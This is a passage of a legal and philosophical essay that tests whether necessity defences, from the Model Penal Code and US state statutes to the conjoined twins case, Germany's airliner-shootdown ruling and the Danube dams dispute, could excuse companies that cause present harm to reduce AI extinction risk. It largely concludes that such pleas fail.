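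The commentary also has less authority than the Code. Herbert Wechsler, the Institute's director, explained in his foreword to the 1985 edition that the Institute had approved the statutory text, while the notes and commentaries were the work of professors. A legislature can enact section 3.02, and a court can apply it, without accepting those professors' views on killing.

The commentary on Hawaii's enacted statute similarly states that the section could justify taking life to avoid a far greater loss of life, and gives the example of a ship's crew who throw passengers out of an overloaded boat. It also describes the defence as covering cases where the harm averted "far outweighed" the harm the law was meant to prevent, although the statute requires only that it be greater.

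Besides appealing to the equal value of lives, the Hawaii authors argue that a person will probably kill one to save many whatever the law says, so punishment would deter nobody. In *The Uplifted Knife*, Adav Noti bases a theory of the whole defence on a similar idea, that it is immoral for the state to punish someone whose conduct in an emergency could not have been affected by the threat of punishment. The claim that people would kill regardless of the law is doubtful. Williams, quoted by Lyons, wrote that shipwrecked sailors rarely kill and eat their comrades, and that horror restrains them more than fear of the law. The argument is also useless for defending present AI harm in advance, because a company that compares expected deaths before a product launch can include the penalty in its calculations, which makes it about as easy to deter as any defendant could be.

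The argument from equal value is much stronger. If nobody breaches the dike, hundreds of people in the town die so that nobody has to cause the deaths of a few on the farm. A law with that result is hard to describe as protecting life. A person who did not know whether she lived on the farm or in the town would want somebody to breach the dike, because she would be more likely to live in the town.

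### Lyons's objection

The commentary compares the weighing of evils to negligence law, in which a jury considers whether a risk was reasonable in view of its usefulness. Lyons thinks the comparison fails in the most important cases, because juries weigh risk against usefulness only when the harm was unintended. If a defendant acted in order to cause the harm, or was substantially certain that he would cause it, the balancing test does not apply, and his good reasons generally do not help him. Yet section 3.02 is largely about harms that people cause deliberately, and Lyons finds no argument in the commentary for weighing them the same way.

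Lyons thinks innocent people lose protection as a result. The mayor has done nothing wrong, but the townspeople may kill him because there are more of them. He no longer has a right not to be killed, only a right to have a court check the count of lives. Lyons adds that the section contains no inherent limit on the deliberate harms it could justify, and that the drafters saw the vagueness of "harm or evil" as an advantage because judges could work out the details case by case.

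Part of this objection is too strong. Lyons accepts that the common law allowed necessity as a defence to harms less serious than killing, and many of those harms are deliberate. The walker who forces the cabin door, for example, means to break it. So the law does weigh some deliberate harms, but it has resisted weighing deliberate killing. This is enough to support Lyons's objection in the mayor's case, but not the objection to section 3.02 as a whole.

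The word "intended" raises a further difficulty. In the tort rule that Lyons relies on, a harm counts as intended if the person was substantially certain that he would cause it. Whoever breaches the dike is certain that the people on the farm will drown, so by that definition he intends their deaths. Lyons's objection would therefore rule out the breach, and the town would flood. Lyons's own proposal, the principle of double effect, uses a narrower definition. It sometimes permits harm that a person foresees but does not aim at, and never permits aiming at an innocent person's death. The principle would probably allow the breach, since the plan would work equally well if the farm were empty, and forbid killing the mayor, whose death is what the invader demands. That seems right in both cases, but Lyons can reach this result only by giving up the definition of intention that his argument from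 tort law depends on.

How far Lyons's objection applies to present AI harm depends on which definition of intent he uses. A company that releases a system with a known error rate is substantially certain to injure people but does not aim to. The objection applies to the company in full under the tort definition, but under the narrower one it applies only where the injury itself produces the benefit, as it would if a laboratory exposed people to a dangerous system to study how they were harmed.

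### What courts and legislatures made of it

Criminal courts have not adopted the commentary's view of killing. Lyons wrote in 2013 that no jurisdiction had allowed either necessity or duress as a defence to homicide. This is too broad, because New York's highest court had allowed the fleeing driver in *Maher* to put necessity to a jury. It appears to be correct for the intentional killing of an innocent person, at least in criminal trials up to that date. In 2000 English judges allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, but they gave permission beforehand and were not trying anyone for a crime. A jury's acquittal would also not appear in reported decisions, because it sets no precedent.

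Lyons doubts that even section 3.02 would have protected the lifeboat defendants. Holmes and his shipmates threw out every man travelling without a wife, without working out how many had to go to keep the boat afloat. Some of the deaths were therefore probably unnecessary on any view, which makes the *William Brown* an awkward example for the Hawaii commentary to use.

State legislators were cautious too. Wechsler's foreword lists thirty-four state codes, enacted between 1962 and 1983, that the Model Penal Code influenced in some part. According to a count by Anders Walker that Lyons quotes, only two of those states adopted the Code's necessity defence as written. The differences between the state statutes can decide a case about a distant catastrophe. Noti treats the statutes as largely interchangeable, which is reasonable for the sudden emergencies he mostly discusses.

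State versions of the rule vary. Section 463 of the Delaware Code is nearly identical to section 35.05 of New York's penal law, in the New York State Senate's *Justification; generally* (2014). Kentucky's rule, in Justia's *Choice of evils* (2025), is closer to the Model Penal Code. Wisconsin's rule, in Justia's *Necessity* (2025), takes an older approach, and the Wisconsin State Legislature publishes the same wording.

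| | Imminence | Margin between the harms | Intentional killing | Own fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | No requirement | Harm averted must be greater | No exclusion; the commentary supports the defence | Defeats the defence only against charges of recklessness or negligence |
| Hawaii | Harm must be imminent | Greater | No exclusion; the commentary supports the defence | Same wording as the Code |
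| Delaware | Injury must be imminent and "about to occur" | Must "clearly outweigh" | No express rule | Any fault in causing the emergency defeats the defence |
| New York | Same as Delaware | Must "clearly outweigh" | No express rule | Same as Delaware |
| Kentucky | Injury must be imminent | Greater | No defence | Defeats the defence only against charges of wantonness or recklessness |
| Wisconsin | Disaster, death or great bodily harm must be imminent | No comparison of harms | Reduces first-degree to second-degree intentional homicide | No express rule |

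All four states and Hawaii restored the imminence requirement that the drafters had left out. Delaware and New York went furthest by also requiring the act to be an "emergency measure". They compare harms by "ordinary standards of intelligence and morality", so an unusual theory of value will not help a defendant, however well he defends it. New York also requires the judge to rule first on whether the facts the defendant claims would amount to a defence if proved, so a defendant who pleads a speculative catastrophe may never get to put it to a jury.

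The Delaware and New York statutes have no express rule on killing, so a murder defendant may raise the defence, at least on the wording of the statute. He would have to show that, by ordinary moral standards, saving the larger number clearly outweighed the killing. Kentucky excludes the defence for intentional homicide but not for accidental killing, so a Kentucky defendant in Maher's position could still raise it.

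Wisconsin's necessity defence requires pressure from "natural physical forces", which excludes anyone who pleads the danger of AI. In *State v. Olsen* (1980), a state appeal court refused the defence to a demonstrator who tried to stop a shipment of nuclear fuel on safety grounds. Under the statute's rule on intentional killing, a sailor in Dudley's position could not go free, but a jury could convict him of a lesser degree of homicide, and he would not have to depend on the government's mercy as Dudley did.

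### A thousand injuries against 8,000 expected deaths

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company can do something that will certainly and seriously injure 1,000 people but will lower by one in a million the chance that an AI catastrophe kills all eight billion people alive. Eight billion multiplied by one in a million is 8,000, so the act averts 8,000 deaths in expectation. Even if each injury counts as much as a death, the expected benefit is eight times the harm. The two would be equal if the act lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in eight million.

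The margin is less secure than it looks. If the company has overestimated its effect tenfold, the act averts only 800 expected deaths, and the comparison goes against it. The company may also be wrong about the direction of the effect. Suppose the act will change the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, but the company is unsure whether it will raise or lower it. If *p* is the probability that the act lowers the chance, the expected number of deaths averted is 8,000 × (2*p* − 1), which exceeds 1,000 only if *p* is above 56.25 per cent. That requires only modest confidence, but people who agree about the danger of AI disagree about whether pressing ahead or holding back increases the danger.

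If we nevertheless accept the company's figures, its plea satisfies clause (a) easily, and on a literal reading too easily. The company seeks to avoid the death of eight billion people, and nothing in the clause directs a court to discount that harm because it is improbable. On this reading, any act aimed at preventing extinction would satisfy the clause, however unlikely it was to work. The commentary's comparison with negligence suggests that courts are meant to weigh risks as well as outcomes, which brings the figure back to 8,000 expected deaths. In New York or Delaware, the company would have to argue that a one-in-a-million chance clearly outweighs a thousand serious injuries by ordinary moral standards, and most jurors would probably disagree.

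Whether clauses (b) and (c) bar the defence depends on which law the company broke. If it injured people in an unlawful medical experiment, and the law on experiments had its own emergency exemption, the company would have to satisfy that exemption and could not use the general defence. If lawmakers had considered the risk of extinction and still decided that AI companies must obey a particular safety rule, the company could not ask a court to reconsider that decision. An ordinary assault statute would raise neither obstacle, because the legislators who passed it presumably had no view about AI.

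The own-fault limit is a bigger obstacle. A board that injures a thousand people relying on a probability nobody can check has probably been reckless in judging the need to act. It would then lose the defence against any charge that requires only recklessness, and under section 2.07 of the Code prosecutors could charge the company itself if its board had authorised the offence. Oddly, the board could still use the defence against a charge of injuring people knowingly, as long as it sincerely believed the act was necessary.

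The Code does not require the harm to be imminent, but all five states do, so the plea would fail there unless the catastrophe was close. The rules on killing do not matter here, because none of the thousand people dies. Even if the company's defence succeeded, the Code would still allow the injured people to sue it.

### An act that almost certainly changes nothing

The remaining question is whether the act is "necessary to avoid" the harm. In 999,999 cases out of a million, the thousand people suffer without the act preventing anything, because either there would have been no catastrophe or it happens despite the act.

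Uncertainty alone cannot defeat the plea, because the law accepts it all the time. The Hawaii paper notes that people may defend themselves against an uplifted knife, though nobody can guarantee that it will come down. The official commentary on section 3.02 approves of an ambulance going through a traffic signal, though on many such journeys the patient would have survived the delay or died anyway. In *Maher*, the driver did not know that the other man was armed. Noti mentions a June 2003 newspaper report about California railway officials who diverted a runaway freight train onto a side track, where they knew it was likely to derail, to stop it from heading towards downtown Los Angeles. The report he cites describes no court ruling on that choice, but the defence exists to cover choices of that kind.

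In all of these cases, though, the act had a substantial chance of making a difference. The knife will probably come down, and the train would probably have reached the city. The passage quoted in the Hawaii text to support acting on uncertain danger refers to a "high degree of probability" of disaster. In the ambulance case, the harm is uncertain too. The driver exposes other people to a small risk of a crash for a modest improvement in the patient's chances, and he may not drive into somebody on purpose to save a few seconds. The company's victims are certain to suffer for a benefit that is only a remote possibility.

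Courts have been unwilling to call an act necessary when it has little prospect of working, as in *Simpson*, the case of the burned draft records. Hawaii's appeal court took a similar view in 1996 of a driver who left a police stop, because driving off was not reasonably designed to avoid the injury he feared. Lyons proposes that section 3.02 requires a belief that the act will avert the harm with "a likelihood greater than mere possibility". He thinks even Dudley and Stephens would fail this test, since killing Parker only improved their chances of living until a ship came. His test seems too strict. The jurors found that the men would probably have died without the food, and a doctor may give a patient a treatment with much worse odds of success than the killing had. But a one-in-a-million reduction in risk would fail even a far more generous version of the test.

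The company's one good reply is that the harm it avoids is the risk itself, which it reduces with certainty. People do treat small risks as harms worth avoiding, which is why governments regulate chemicals in drinking water. Suppose a contaminant in the world's food gives each of eight billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, and somebody can remove it by an act that injures 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths averted is again 8,000, but here the actual number would almost certainly be within a couple of hundred of that. Few people would deny that the act was necessary to avoid those deaths. The company can argue that if a one-in-a-million risk to each person is enough of a harm in the contaminant case, it should be enough in the case of AI.

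The arithmetic is the same, but in the food case each person has a separate small chance, and together these chances produce a result that almost certainly happens. In the AI case everybody shares a single chance, which accumulates only if the company repeats the act. Ten thousand repetitions, each with the same effect, would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and injure ten million people. A jury could also check the claim about the food against death records, but it could not check the company's claim that way.

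These differences explain why a court would treat the cases differently. They do not show that someone who cares only about expected value is mistaken, and such a person may add that losing everyone at once is worse than losing the same expected number separately. But if "necessary" covers any reduction in a large enough risk, the word no longer excludes anything. Even a saboteur who wanted to injure the company's staff because he thought its work raised the risk by one in a million could then plead necessity.

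The plea would be much stronger if the harmful act reduced the risk by more. If one act that injured 1,000 people lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in a hundred, it would avert 80 million deaths in expectation, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of making a difference is not so far from the ambulance example. A company that had good evidence for that figure, and no less harmful way to achieve the same result, would have a real argument under section 3.02 as drafted. It would have no defence in Wisconsin, and in New York it would still have to show that the catastrophe was about to occur through no fault of its own.

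## People who would die anyway: the conjoined twins and the hijacked aircraft

The jurors in the *Mignonette* case found that Richard Parker would probably have died before the men who ate him, and the judges still convicted his killers of murder. Two later courts considered more closely whether it matters that a victim is about to die. In 2000 English judges allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although everyone knew the operation would kill one of them. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court overturned a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with passengers on board. Judges in both countries said that every human life has equal value, but they reached opposite results.

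Both cases concerned permission sought before acting. They are therefore closer than a murder trial to the case for accepting present AI harms, whose proponents also seek permission in advance. Proponents can also argue, much as in these cases, that the victims would die anyway, because the catastrophe would kill them too.

### Jodie and Mary

On 8 August 2000 a woman at St Mary's Hospital in Manchester gave birth to twin girls joined at the pelvis. The Court of Appeal judges called them Jodie and Mary to protect the family (*In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)*, reported in 2001). Each girl had her own brain, heart and lungs, and Jodie's seemed normal. Mary had a severely underdeveloped brain, a heart that barely pumped and no working lung tissue. A single baby in her condition would have died soon after birth, but Mary lived because a shared artery carried Jodie's oxygenated blood into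 her body.

A cardiologist compared Jodie's heart to that of a person who had suddenly grown to ten feet tall. He expected it to fail within three to six months, which would kill both girls. In a second opinion, a surgeon at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital, thought the twins might live for many months or even a few years, though probably not in the long term. If surgeons separated them, Jodie could expect a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes of the artery being closed.

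The parents, devout Roman Catholics who had come from abroad for treatment, refused to consent. They regarded the girls as equals and would not agree to kill one to save the other. The hospital asked the High Court to declare the operation lawful. Mr Justice Johnson did so, reasoning that the surgeons would merely be withdrawing Mary's blood supply, much as doctors may sometimes stop feeding a patient who cannot recover.

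On the parents' appeal, all three judges rejected that reasoning. Cutting into Mary's body and closing the artery was a positive act that would kill her, so they needed another explanation of why it would not be murder. They dismissed the appeal on 22 September 2000, each for somewhat different reasons. The surgeons operated that November. Mary died and Jodie survived.

### Why it would not be murder

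Lord Justice Ward first found that the surgeons would intend Mary's death even though they did not want it, because English law treats a person as intending any result that he knows to be virtually certain. He also rejected the principle of double effect. He could see how it applied to a doctor whose painkillers shorten a dying patient's life, but not where an operation benefits one patient and kills another.

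Ward relied instead on a conflict of duties. The doctors owed a duty to each girl, and they would kill Mary by operating and Jodie by not operating. He thought it made no difference that one death would result from an act and the other from an omission. Since the law could not condemn both choices, it had to let the doctors choose the lesser evil.

Ward added an argument from self-defence. Mary's use of Jodie's heart would kill Jodie "as surely as a slow drip of poison". He compared Mary to a six-year-old boy who fires a gun at everyone in a school playground. The boy is too young to commit a crime, but someone may lawfully kill him to protect the others.

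To decide which death was the lesser evil, Ward had to weigh the girls' interests without ranking their lives. He said he was comparing only what the operation could do for each of them. It offered Jodie a normal life, and it would take from Mary a few months of a life that was ending anyway. The distinction is less clear than he suggested, because the benefit of an operation depends on how long and how well the patient will live afterwards. He also wrote that Mary had a right to life but "little right to be alive", which is hard to reconcile with giving the two girls equal standing. Still, his distinction gives nobody a reason to kill a child as disabled as Mary whose survival threatens no one else.

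Lord Justice Brooke treated the case as one of necessity proper and took his test from Sir James Stephen, a Victorian judge. Under that test, the act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, do no more than is reasonably necessary for that purpose, and inflict no evil disproportionate to the one it avoids. Brooke thought the operation met all three conditions.

He also had to explain why *Dudley and Stephens* did not rule out the defence. He answered Coleridge's question about comparing lives by saying that Mary was "self-designated" for an early death, so nobody had to choose a victim. He drew on J. C. Smith's account of the man frozen on the ladder at Zeebrugge, and on advice rabbis gave the parents of conjoined twins in Philadelphia in 1977. The rabbis imagined two men jumping from a burning aeroplane. One man's parachute fails and he grabs the other's legs. If the working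 parachute cannot hold both, the man wearing it may kick the other away, because the other man was already "designated for death".

In the rabbis' other example, bandits surround a caravan and offer to spare everyone if the travellers hand over one named man for execution. The rabbis thought the travellers could surrender him, on the assumption that he was designated for death. But the man with the failed parachute was falling to his death whatever anybody else did, whereas the traveller was in special danger only because the bandits had named him. If being named is enough to designate someone for death, a criminal can remove anyone's protection by naming him.

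Brooke's own example, given a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, was an aircraft with no pilot that was out of control, running out of fuel and heading for a crowded town. The people inside would die anyway, and bringing it down on waste ground would kill them sooner but save the town. He thought the reasoning about the ladder applied here too.

Lord Justice Robert Walker argued that the operation would be good for Mary as well. It would give her a whole body of her own, if only in death, and continued life held nothing for her except possible pain. He said that her death was not the surgeons' purpose and that she would die because her body could not sustain her. Ward and Brooke agreed with him about the result but not about Mary's interests, since the operation took away the life she had and gave her nothing she could use. They were surely right, because nobody would trade months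 of life for a few minutes as a separate person under anaesthetic. Walker's argument was the weakest that any of the judges gave, and the closest any of them came to saying that the victim shared in the benefit.

All three English judges also drew on Justice Wilson's reasoning in *Perka* about conflicting legal duties, but they applied it to killing. Wilson had excluded killing from her justification, saying that no court could declare it rightful. Ward quoted her and agreed with her about conflicting duties, but disagreed with her about killing.

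### How far the ruling reaches

Ward feared that people would read the decision as allowing a doctor to kill any patient who could not survive, so he confined it to cases that meet three conditions. It must be impossible to save one person without causing the other's death. The other person's continued existence must inevitably kill the first within a short time. And the first person must be capable of living independently, while the other could not, whatever the treatment.

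Few cases apart from conjoined twins could meet all of these conditions. Wheeler (2019), in *Separating conjoined twins*, doubts that surgeons today could safely rely on the ruling even for twins. A surgeon who sacrificed one twin might have to persuade a jury that the killing was not murder, or that a defence applied. Wheeler adds that if conjoined twins value being joined, a court might delay separation until the children were old enough to decide for themselves.

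Brooke's reasoning is broader than Ward's and removes some obstacles that an AI developer would otherwise face. He held that the threat need not come from a wrongdoer and that necessity does not require a sudden emergency, so surgeons can plan for weeks and still rely on it. But he coupled this with the safeguard of court approval, because doctors can nearly always wait until twins are past the newborn stage and so have time to put the facts before a court. Anyone who relies on his view of timing should accept the safeguard too, since a company with months to plan a release also has months to submit it to an independent judge.

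### The airliner statute

In January 2003 an armed man seized a light aircraft and circled over the banks of Frankfurt, threatening to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could telephone the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after they met his demands. Two years later, with this incident and the September 2001 attacks in mind, the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that it was going to be used to kill people and that shooting it down was the only way to prevent this. Pilots first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft.

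Six people who said they flew often challenged the law, arguing that it allowed the state to kill them as victims of someone else's crime. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared section 14(3) void on two grounds. One was that the federal parliament had no power to enact the provision, because the German constitution, the Basic Law, lets the armed forces help in a disaster but not with military weapons.

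The other ground was human dignity. Under the Basic Law, parliament may limit the right to life by statute, but it may never violate anyone's dignity, which the judges took to require, among other things, that the state not treat a person as a mere object. The passengers of a hijacked plane cannot escape the hijackers or, if the air force fires, the attack. On the judges' reasoning, a state that shoots them down decides alone whether they live and kills them as a means of saving others. The state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but however many there are, it may do so only by means that the constitution allows.

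The phrase "as a means" arguably does not fit the passengers, because their deaths save nobody and a missile would work just as well if the plane carried only its hijackers. In this respect they resemble the people on the farm below the dike in the Model Penal Code commentary, not the mayor. The judges' better point is that the state would be making a decision about helpless people's lives that it has no right to make. A critic can answer that the people in the target building are just as helpless, and that a government that does not shoot has also made a decision about their lives.

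Whether that answer succeeds depends on whether the state's duty not to kill is stricter than its duty to rescue. The German judges thought it was. Ward denied that the distinction mattered for the doctors, and his argument from conflicting duties requires the two duties to be equally strong. The two courts therefore disagreed about principle as well as facts. *Hijacked Airplanes* takes an approach like Ward's for officials. It argues that the passengers' right against attack conflicts with the other victims' right to protection, that appeals to rights cannot settle the conflict, and that the state may therefore save the greater number.

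### Doubts in the air, and claims about the passengers

The judges also doubted that a minister would know enough to give the order. Vereinigung Cockpit, an association of pilots, told them that an interceptor cannot safely get very close, that its crew learns little even when it can see the aircraft, and that the hijackers' aims generally remain a guess until the end. A cabin crew organisation said that messages pass from cabin to cockpit to ground through channels that often fail, while the situation on board can change within seconds. The Frankfurt hijacker, for example, had threatened a crash and then landed. The judges treated this uncertainty as an additional reason for their decision, not its basis, so they would have struck down the law even if ministers could get better information.

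The judges then considered several claims meant to make the passengers' deaths easier to justify. One was that people accept the risk of such an order when they board a plane, which the judges called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Another was that the passengers had become part of the weapon. The judges thought this denied that the passengers were human beings.

They gave two answers to the claim that the passengers were doomed anyway. First, life and dignity receive the same protection however long a person has left to live. Second, the uncertainty about the hijacking extends to whether the passengers will die, so officials usually cannot establish that nobody on board can be saved.

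An aircraft carrying only attackers is different because the state does not treat them as objects when it holds them responsible for what they have chosen to do, and they can save themselves at any moment by turning away. If officials misunderstand their intentions, those on board can correct the mistake by cooperating, so the judges made them bear the risk of error. The judges would therefore have accepted section 14(3) for such an aircraft if the federal parliament had had the power to enact it. Because parliament lacked that power, the entire provision fell. Lepsius points out in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* that this left the federal government without legal means of shooting down even a plane full of terrorists, because the police had no suitable aircraft and the air force had no authority to do it.

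### The argument about lives nearly over

Many German-speaking lawyers have continued to debate whether the doomed passengers may be killed. Taferner's *Combating Terrorism at the Expense of Innocent People* reviews the debate and defends the majority view that killing them is unlawful. The minority thinks it perverse to require people on the ground, who could live, to die alongside passengers who have no chance of surviving. It argues that nobody selects the victims arbitrarily, that the missile only brings forward deaths the hijackers have already arranged, and that forbidding the shot in the name of protecting life would mean that more people die.

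Taferner replies that a late rescue is always imaginable, and that a person's last minutes may be precious as time to pray or say goodbye. She also cites others' objection that if having little time left to live made killing someone lawful, doctors could kill dying patients for their organs.

The organ comparison is weaker than it seems. A surgeon who takes a dying patient's heart uses the patient's body to save somebody else, and the patient was no part of what threatened that person. The passengers die because no one can stop the plane without killing them, not because anyone needs their bodies. A supporter of the minority view can therefore condemn the surgeon without giving up that view. The point about forecasts is stronger. Mary's doctors had weeks of scans and a second opinion, and although the specialists disagreed about how long the twins would live, nobody thought that Mary could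 ever breathe for herself. A defence minister would have only a few minutes to decide, with poor communications.

Apart from the difference in evidence, Mary's body was draining Jodie's heart, whereas the passengers were harming nobody. Ward's comparison with self-defence therefore cannot justify shooting down their plane. Brooke's reasoning might, and his example of a pilotless aircraft suggests he would have considered it. But the example removes most of what troubled the German judges, because everybody knows the plane will crash and there are no hijackers who might change their minds.

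The majority view also forbids counting lives. Taferner explains this by comparing the value of a life to infinity. A hundred times infinity is still infinity, so on this comparison a hundred lives are worth no more than one. Taken literally, this would also give a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone an infinite expected loss, which would rule out driving an ambulance. It would also give a lifeboat crew no reason to steer towards a hundred drowning people instead of one. The ban makes more sense as a rule about what may justify killing, and such a rule doesn't need to assign a value to a life.

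In the German Cat King case of 1988, two people had convinced a man that a demon of that name would destroy millions of people unless he killed a particular woman. He stabbed her, but she survived. According to Taferner, the Supreme Court applied the ban and held that necessity could not justify killing one person even to save a million others or the whole human race. The demon was imaginary, but the judges' reasoning did not depend on that. Of these cases, this one most directly rejects killing to prevent human extinction.

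### The pilot's position

The Constitutional Court left open how a criminal court should treat a pilot who shot down the plane anyway. Two sections of the German Criminal Code deal with necessity, one as a justification and the other as an excuse. Under section 34, which provides the justification, a person facing a present danger that nobody can avert in another way does not act unlawfully if the interest he protects substantially outweighs the interest he harms, and if his act is an adequate means of averting the danger. On the majority view, the pilot cannot rely on section 34 because no number of lives outweighs even one.

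Section 35 excuses someone who does wrong to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty that cannot otherwise be averted, but only if the danger is to himself, a relative or someone close to him. A pilot who shot down the plane to save his daughter in the target building might qualify, but one who did it to save a thousand strangers would not. This limit makes sense if the section exists to excuse people whose fear or love was too strong to resist. The section fits the second pilot's case badly, because he was under no such pressure and acted for a better reason.

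For this reason, some lawyers would allow an excuse that the Code does not contain. *Hijacked Airplanes* argues that a private person who shot the plane down would commit a criminal wrong but should be excused. Unlike a justification, an excuse leaves the shot unlawful. The Code allows people to defend themselves against an unlawful attack, so a passenger who could somehow disable the fighter would be entitled to do so. The pilot's excuse also would not cover a minister who ordered him to fire, since the Code punishes each participant according to his own guilt. Others would allow the pilot a full justification in a criminal court. That would let the state obtain through its pilots what the constitution stops it from authorising, and it would make the Constitutional Court's decision nearly pointless.

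An AI developer would face different obstacles under section 35. He would meet the requirement that the danger threaten him or someone close to him, since an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone. But the danger must also be present, and the excuse may fail if he could be expected to accept the danger, in particular because he caused it. That exception could easily apply to someone who helped build the dangerous system.

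### When the catastrophe would kill the victims too

A developer who sells the police an unreliable face-recognition system to help prevent an AI catastrophe can defend the wrongful arrests in two ways. He can say that a wrongly jailed man has less to lose than it appears, because the man may die in the catastrophe anyway, or that the harm done to the man makes him safer. Only the first argument fits Mary and the airline passengers. They had very little time left to lose, but death did not benefit the passengers, and it did not benefit Mary unless we accept Walker's view of her interests.

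The argument from doom is the only one available for people whom an act would kill, since they would not be alive to benefit from preventing the catastrophe. It requires the catastrophe to be both close and nearly certain. Suppose a woman of thirty would otherwise live another fifty years, and a catastrophe, if it comes, will come in ten. If its probability is 90 per cent, she can expect to live another fourteen years (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50). If it is 10 per cent, she can expect 46. Mary, by comparison, could expect several months. Even if the catastrophe were only one year away and 99 per cent certain, the woman could expect about eighteen months (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50), and most people who fear AI would not make such a confident forecast.

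A woman in that position would still differ from Mary, because neither her body nor her conduct is bringing the catastrophe about. She would also differ from the aircraft's passengers, who were trapped inside the thing that had to be destroyed. Most victims of present AI harm have no such connection to the source of the danger, so anyone who proposes to hurt them must explain why preventing the catastrophe requires it.

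It also matters who doomed the victims. Mary was dying before any surgeon made a decision. An AI catastrophe will happen only if people build the systems that cause it, and some of those people might be the ones arguing that their victims would have died anyway. A hijacker who killed a passenger ten minutes before the crash could not defend himself by saying that she was about to die. A developer who is helping to create the danger is in a similar position, though he does not want the catastrophe. A government trying to contain a danger that others created is not in that position, and its duty to protect its population resembles the doctors' duty to Jodie. A company has no such duty to mankind, so Ward's argument from conflicting duties would not help it.

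The argument from shared benefit is stronger for lesser harms, and its strength depends on how much safer the victim becomes. American regulators commonly value preventing one expected death at around $10 million. At that rate, lowering a man's risk of death by one in a hundred thousand is worth $100 to him, and hardly anyone would spend a night in a cell, wrongly accused, for $100. If the same night lowered his risk by one in a hundred, it would be worth $100,000, and many people would accept. The developer would then leave the man better off by his own standards, which no one could say of what was done to Mary. But one product is unlikely to reduce the chance of catastrophe by anywhere near that much.

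The aircraft law tests a more general form of the argument, in which everyone benefits in advance and nobody yet knows who will be hurt. People who fly spend most of their time on the ground, so if shooting down a plane kills 150 passengers but saves a thousand people in an office tower, a law permitting it slightly lowers everyone's risk of death, including that of the six people who challenged it. The judges did not discuss this calculation, but it could hardly have changed their minds, because they thought people do not agree to such an order by boarding. The calculation is a good reason for a population to adopt such a rule after debate, but it cannot show that the people who die under the rule agreed to it. A parliament that considered it would still have had to respect their dignity.

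German law is much less strict about injuries that do not kill. Section 34 lets courts weigh them, and the Constitutional Court said that whether the state has treated someone as an object depends on the situation. A wrongly arrested man can usually demand a lawyer and a hearing, so the law still treats him as a person with rights. That would be harder to say if officials knew the system was likely to be wrong about him and withheld this from the court to keep the system in use.

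One passage in the aircraft judgment gives the AI argument some room. The government's supporters had suggested that a citizen may have a duty to sacrifice his life when nothing else can protect the community and its legal order from an attack intended to destroy them. The judges did not decide whether such a duty exists, because hijackers do not threaten the state's survival. They can therefore be cited only for the possibility that it exists. Human extinction would destroy every community, but the suggested duty concerns deliberate attacks, and an AI accident would not be one. It also requires that nothing else can protect the community, which is hard to claim while governments could still restrict the work that creates the danger.

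Consent would remove much of the difficulty for lesser harms. Taferner notes that under German and Austrian law even a genuine request does not make killing lawful, but the law lets people agree to many smaller risks, as volunteers in drug trials do. People do not agree to wrongful arrest by living in a city whose police use face recognition, just as passengers do not agree to be shot down by buying an airline ticket. The defence minister could not have asked the passengers of a hijacked plane what they wanted. A developer usually has time to ask, and if it decides not to because people would probably refuse, it cannot then rely on what they would reasonably have wanted.

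## A distant and uncertain danger: Hungary's necessity plea over the Danube dams

A defence minister would have only minutes to decide about a hijacked airliner, and Jodie's cardiologist expected her heart to fail within three to six months. Nobody knows when an AI catastrophe would happen, and many experts doubt that one will. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997) is a closer comparison. Hungary had broken a treaty because it feared for its groundwater and Budapest's wells, but the damage would have come slowly, and Hungarian scientists were not certain it would come at all.

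### When a state may plead necessity

A state that breaks an obligation to another state is normally responsible for the breach, but it can sometimes escape responsibility by pleading necessity. Article 25 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets the conditions for this plea. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote the articles, and the UN General Assembly annexed them to a resolution without making them a treaty.

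Under Article 25, a state may break an obligation only if nothing else would protect one of its essential interests from a "grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The plea also fails if the obligation itself rules it out, or if the state contributed to the emergency.

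Most of these conditions resemble elements of the criminal defence, such as imminence, the lack of a legal alternative and the own-fault limit. The condition about other states' interests differs from the Model Penal Code's choice of evils because its wording does not call for comparing the harm averted with the harm done. If the breach seriously damaged an essential interest of the other state, the plea fails however much harm the breach prevented.

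The judges in the Danube case used an earlier version, the Commission's draft Article 33 of 1980. Its conditions were much the same, though it did not mention the international community. It also barred the plea where the obligation came from a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The 2001 articles kept that bar in a separate provision. Most international lawyers count the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, so a state that bombed a foreign data centre to enforce the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would probably have to rely on self-defence or the Security Council rather than necessity.

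### The treaty and the breach

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest, to produce electricity, improve shipping and prevent floods. The main power plant was to stand at Gabčíkovo, in Czechoslovakia. Engineers planned to run it in peak mode, storing river water in a 60-square-kilometre reservoir and releasing it when demand for electricity was highest. Hungary would build another dam downstream at Nagymaros to even out the resulting surges.

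Hungary later argued that the project would have sent most of the Danube's water down a canal, leaving little in the old riverbed, lowering the groundwater and killing the plants and animals of the flood plain. It also argued that the dam at Nagymaros would have eroded the riverbed downstream, beside the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Hungary called this "a state of ecological necessity".

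Hungary's conduct had not been consistent. In 1983 it asked to slow the work down, mainly for economic reasons. In February 1989 it agreed with Czechoslovakia to finish fifteen months early. That May, under heavy public criticism and during a change of political system, it suspended work at Nagymaros, and in October it abandoned the dam. By then builders had finished most of the Gabčíkovo section, but at Nagymaros they had built only dykes and a temporary barrier.

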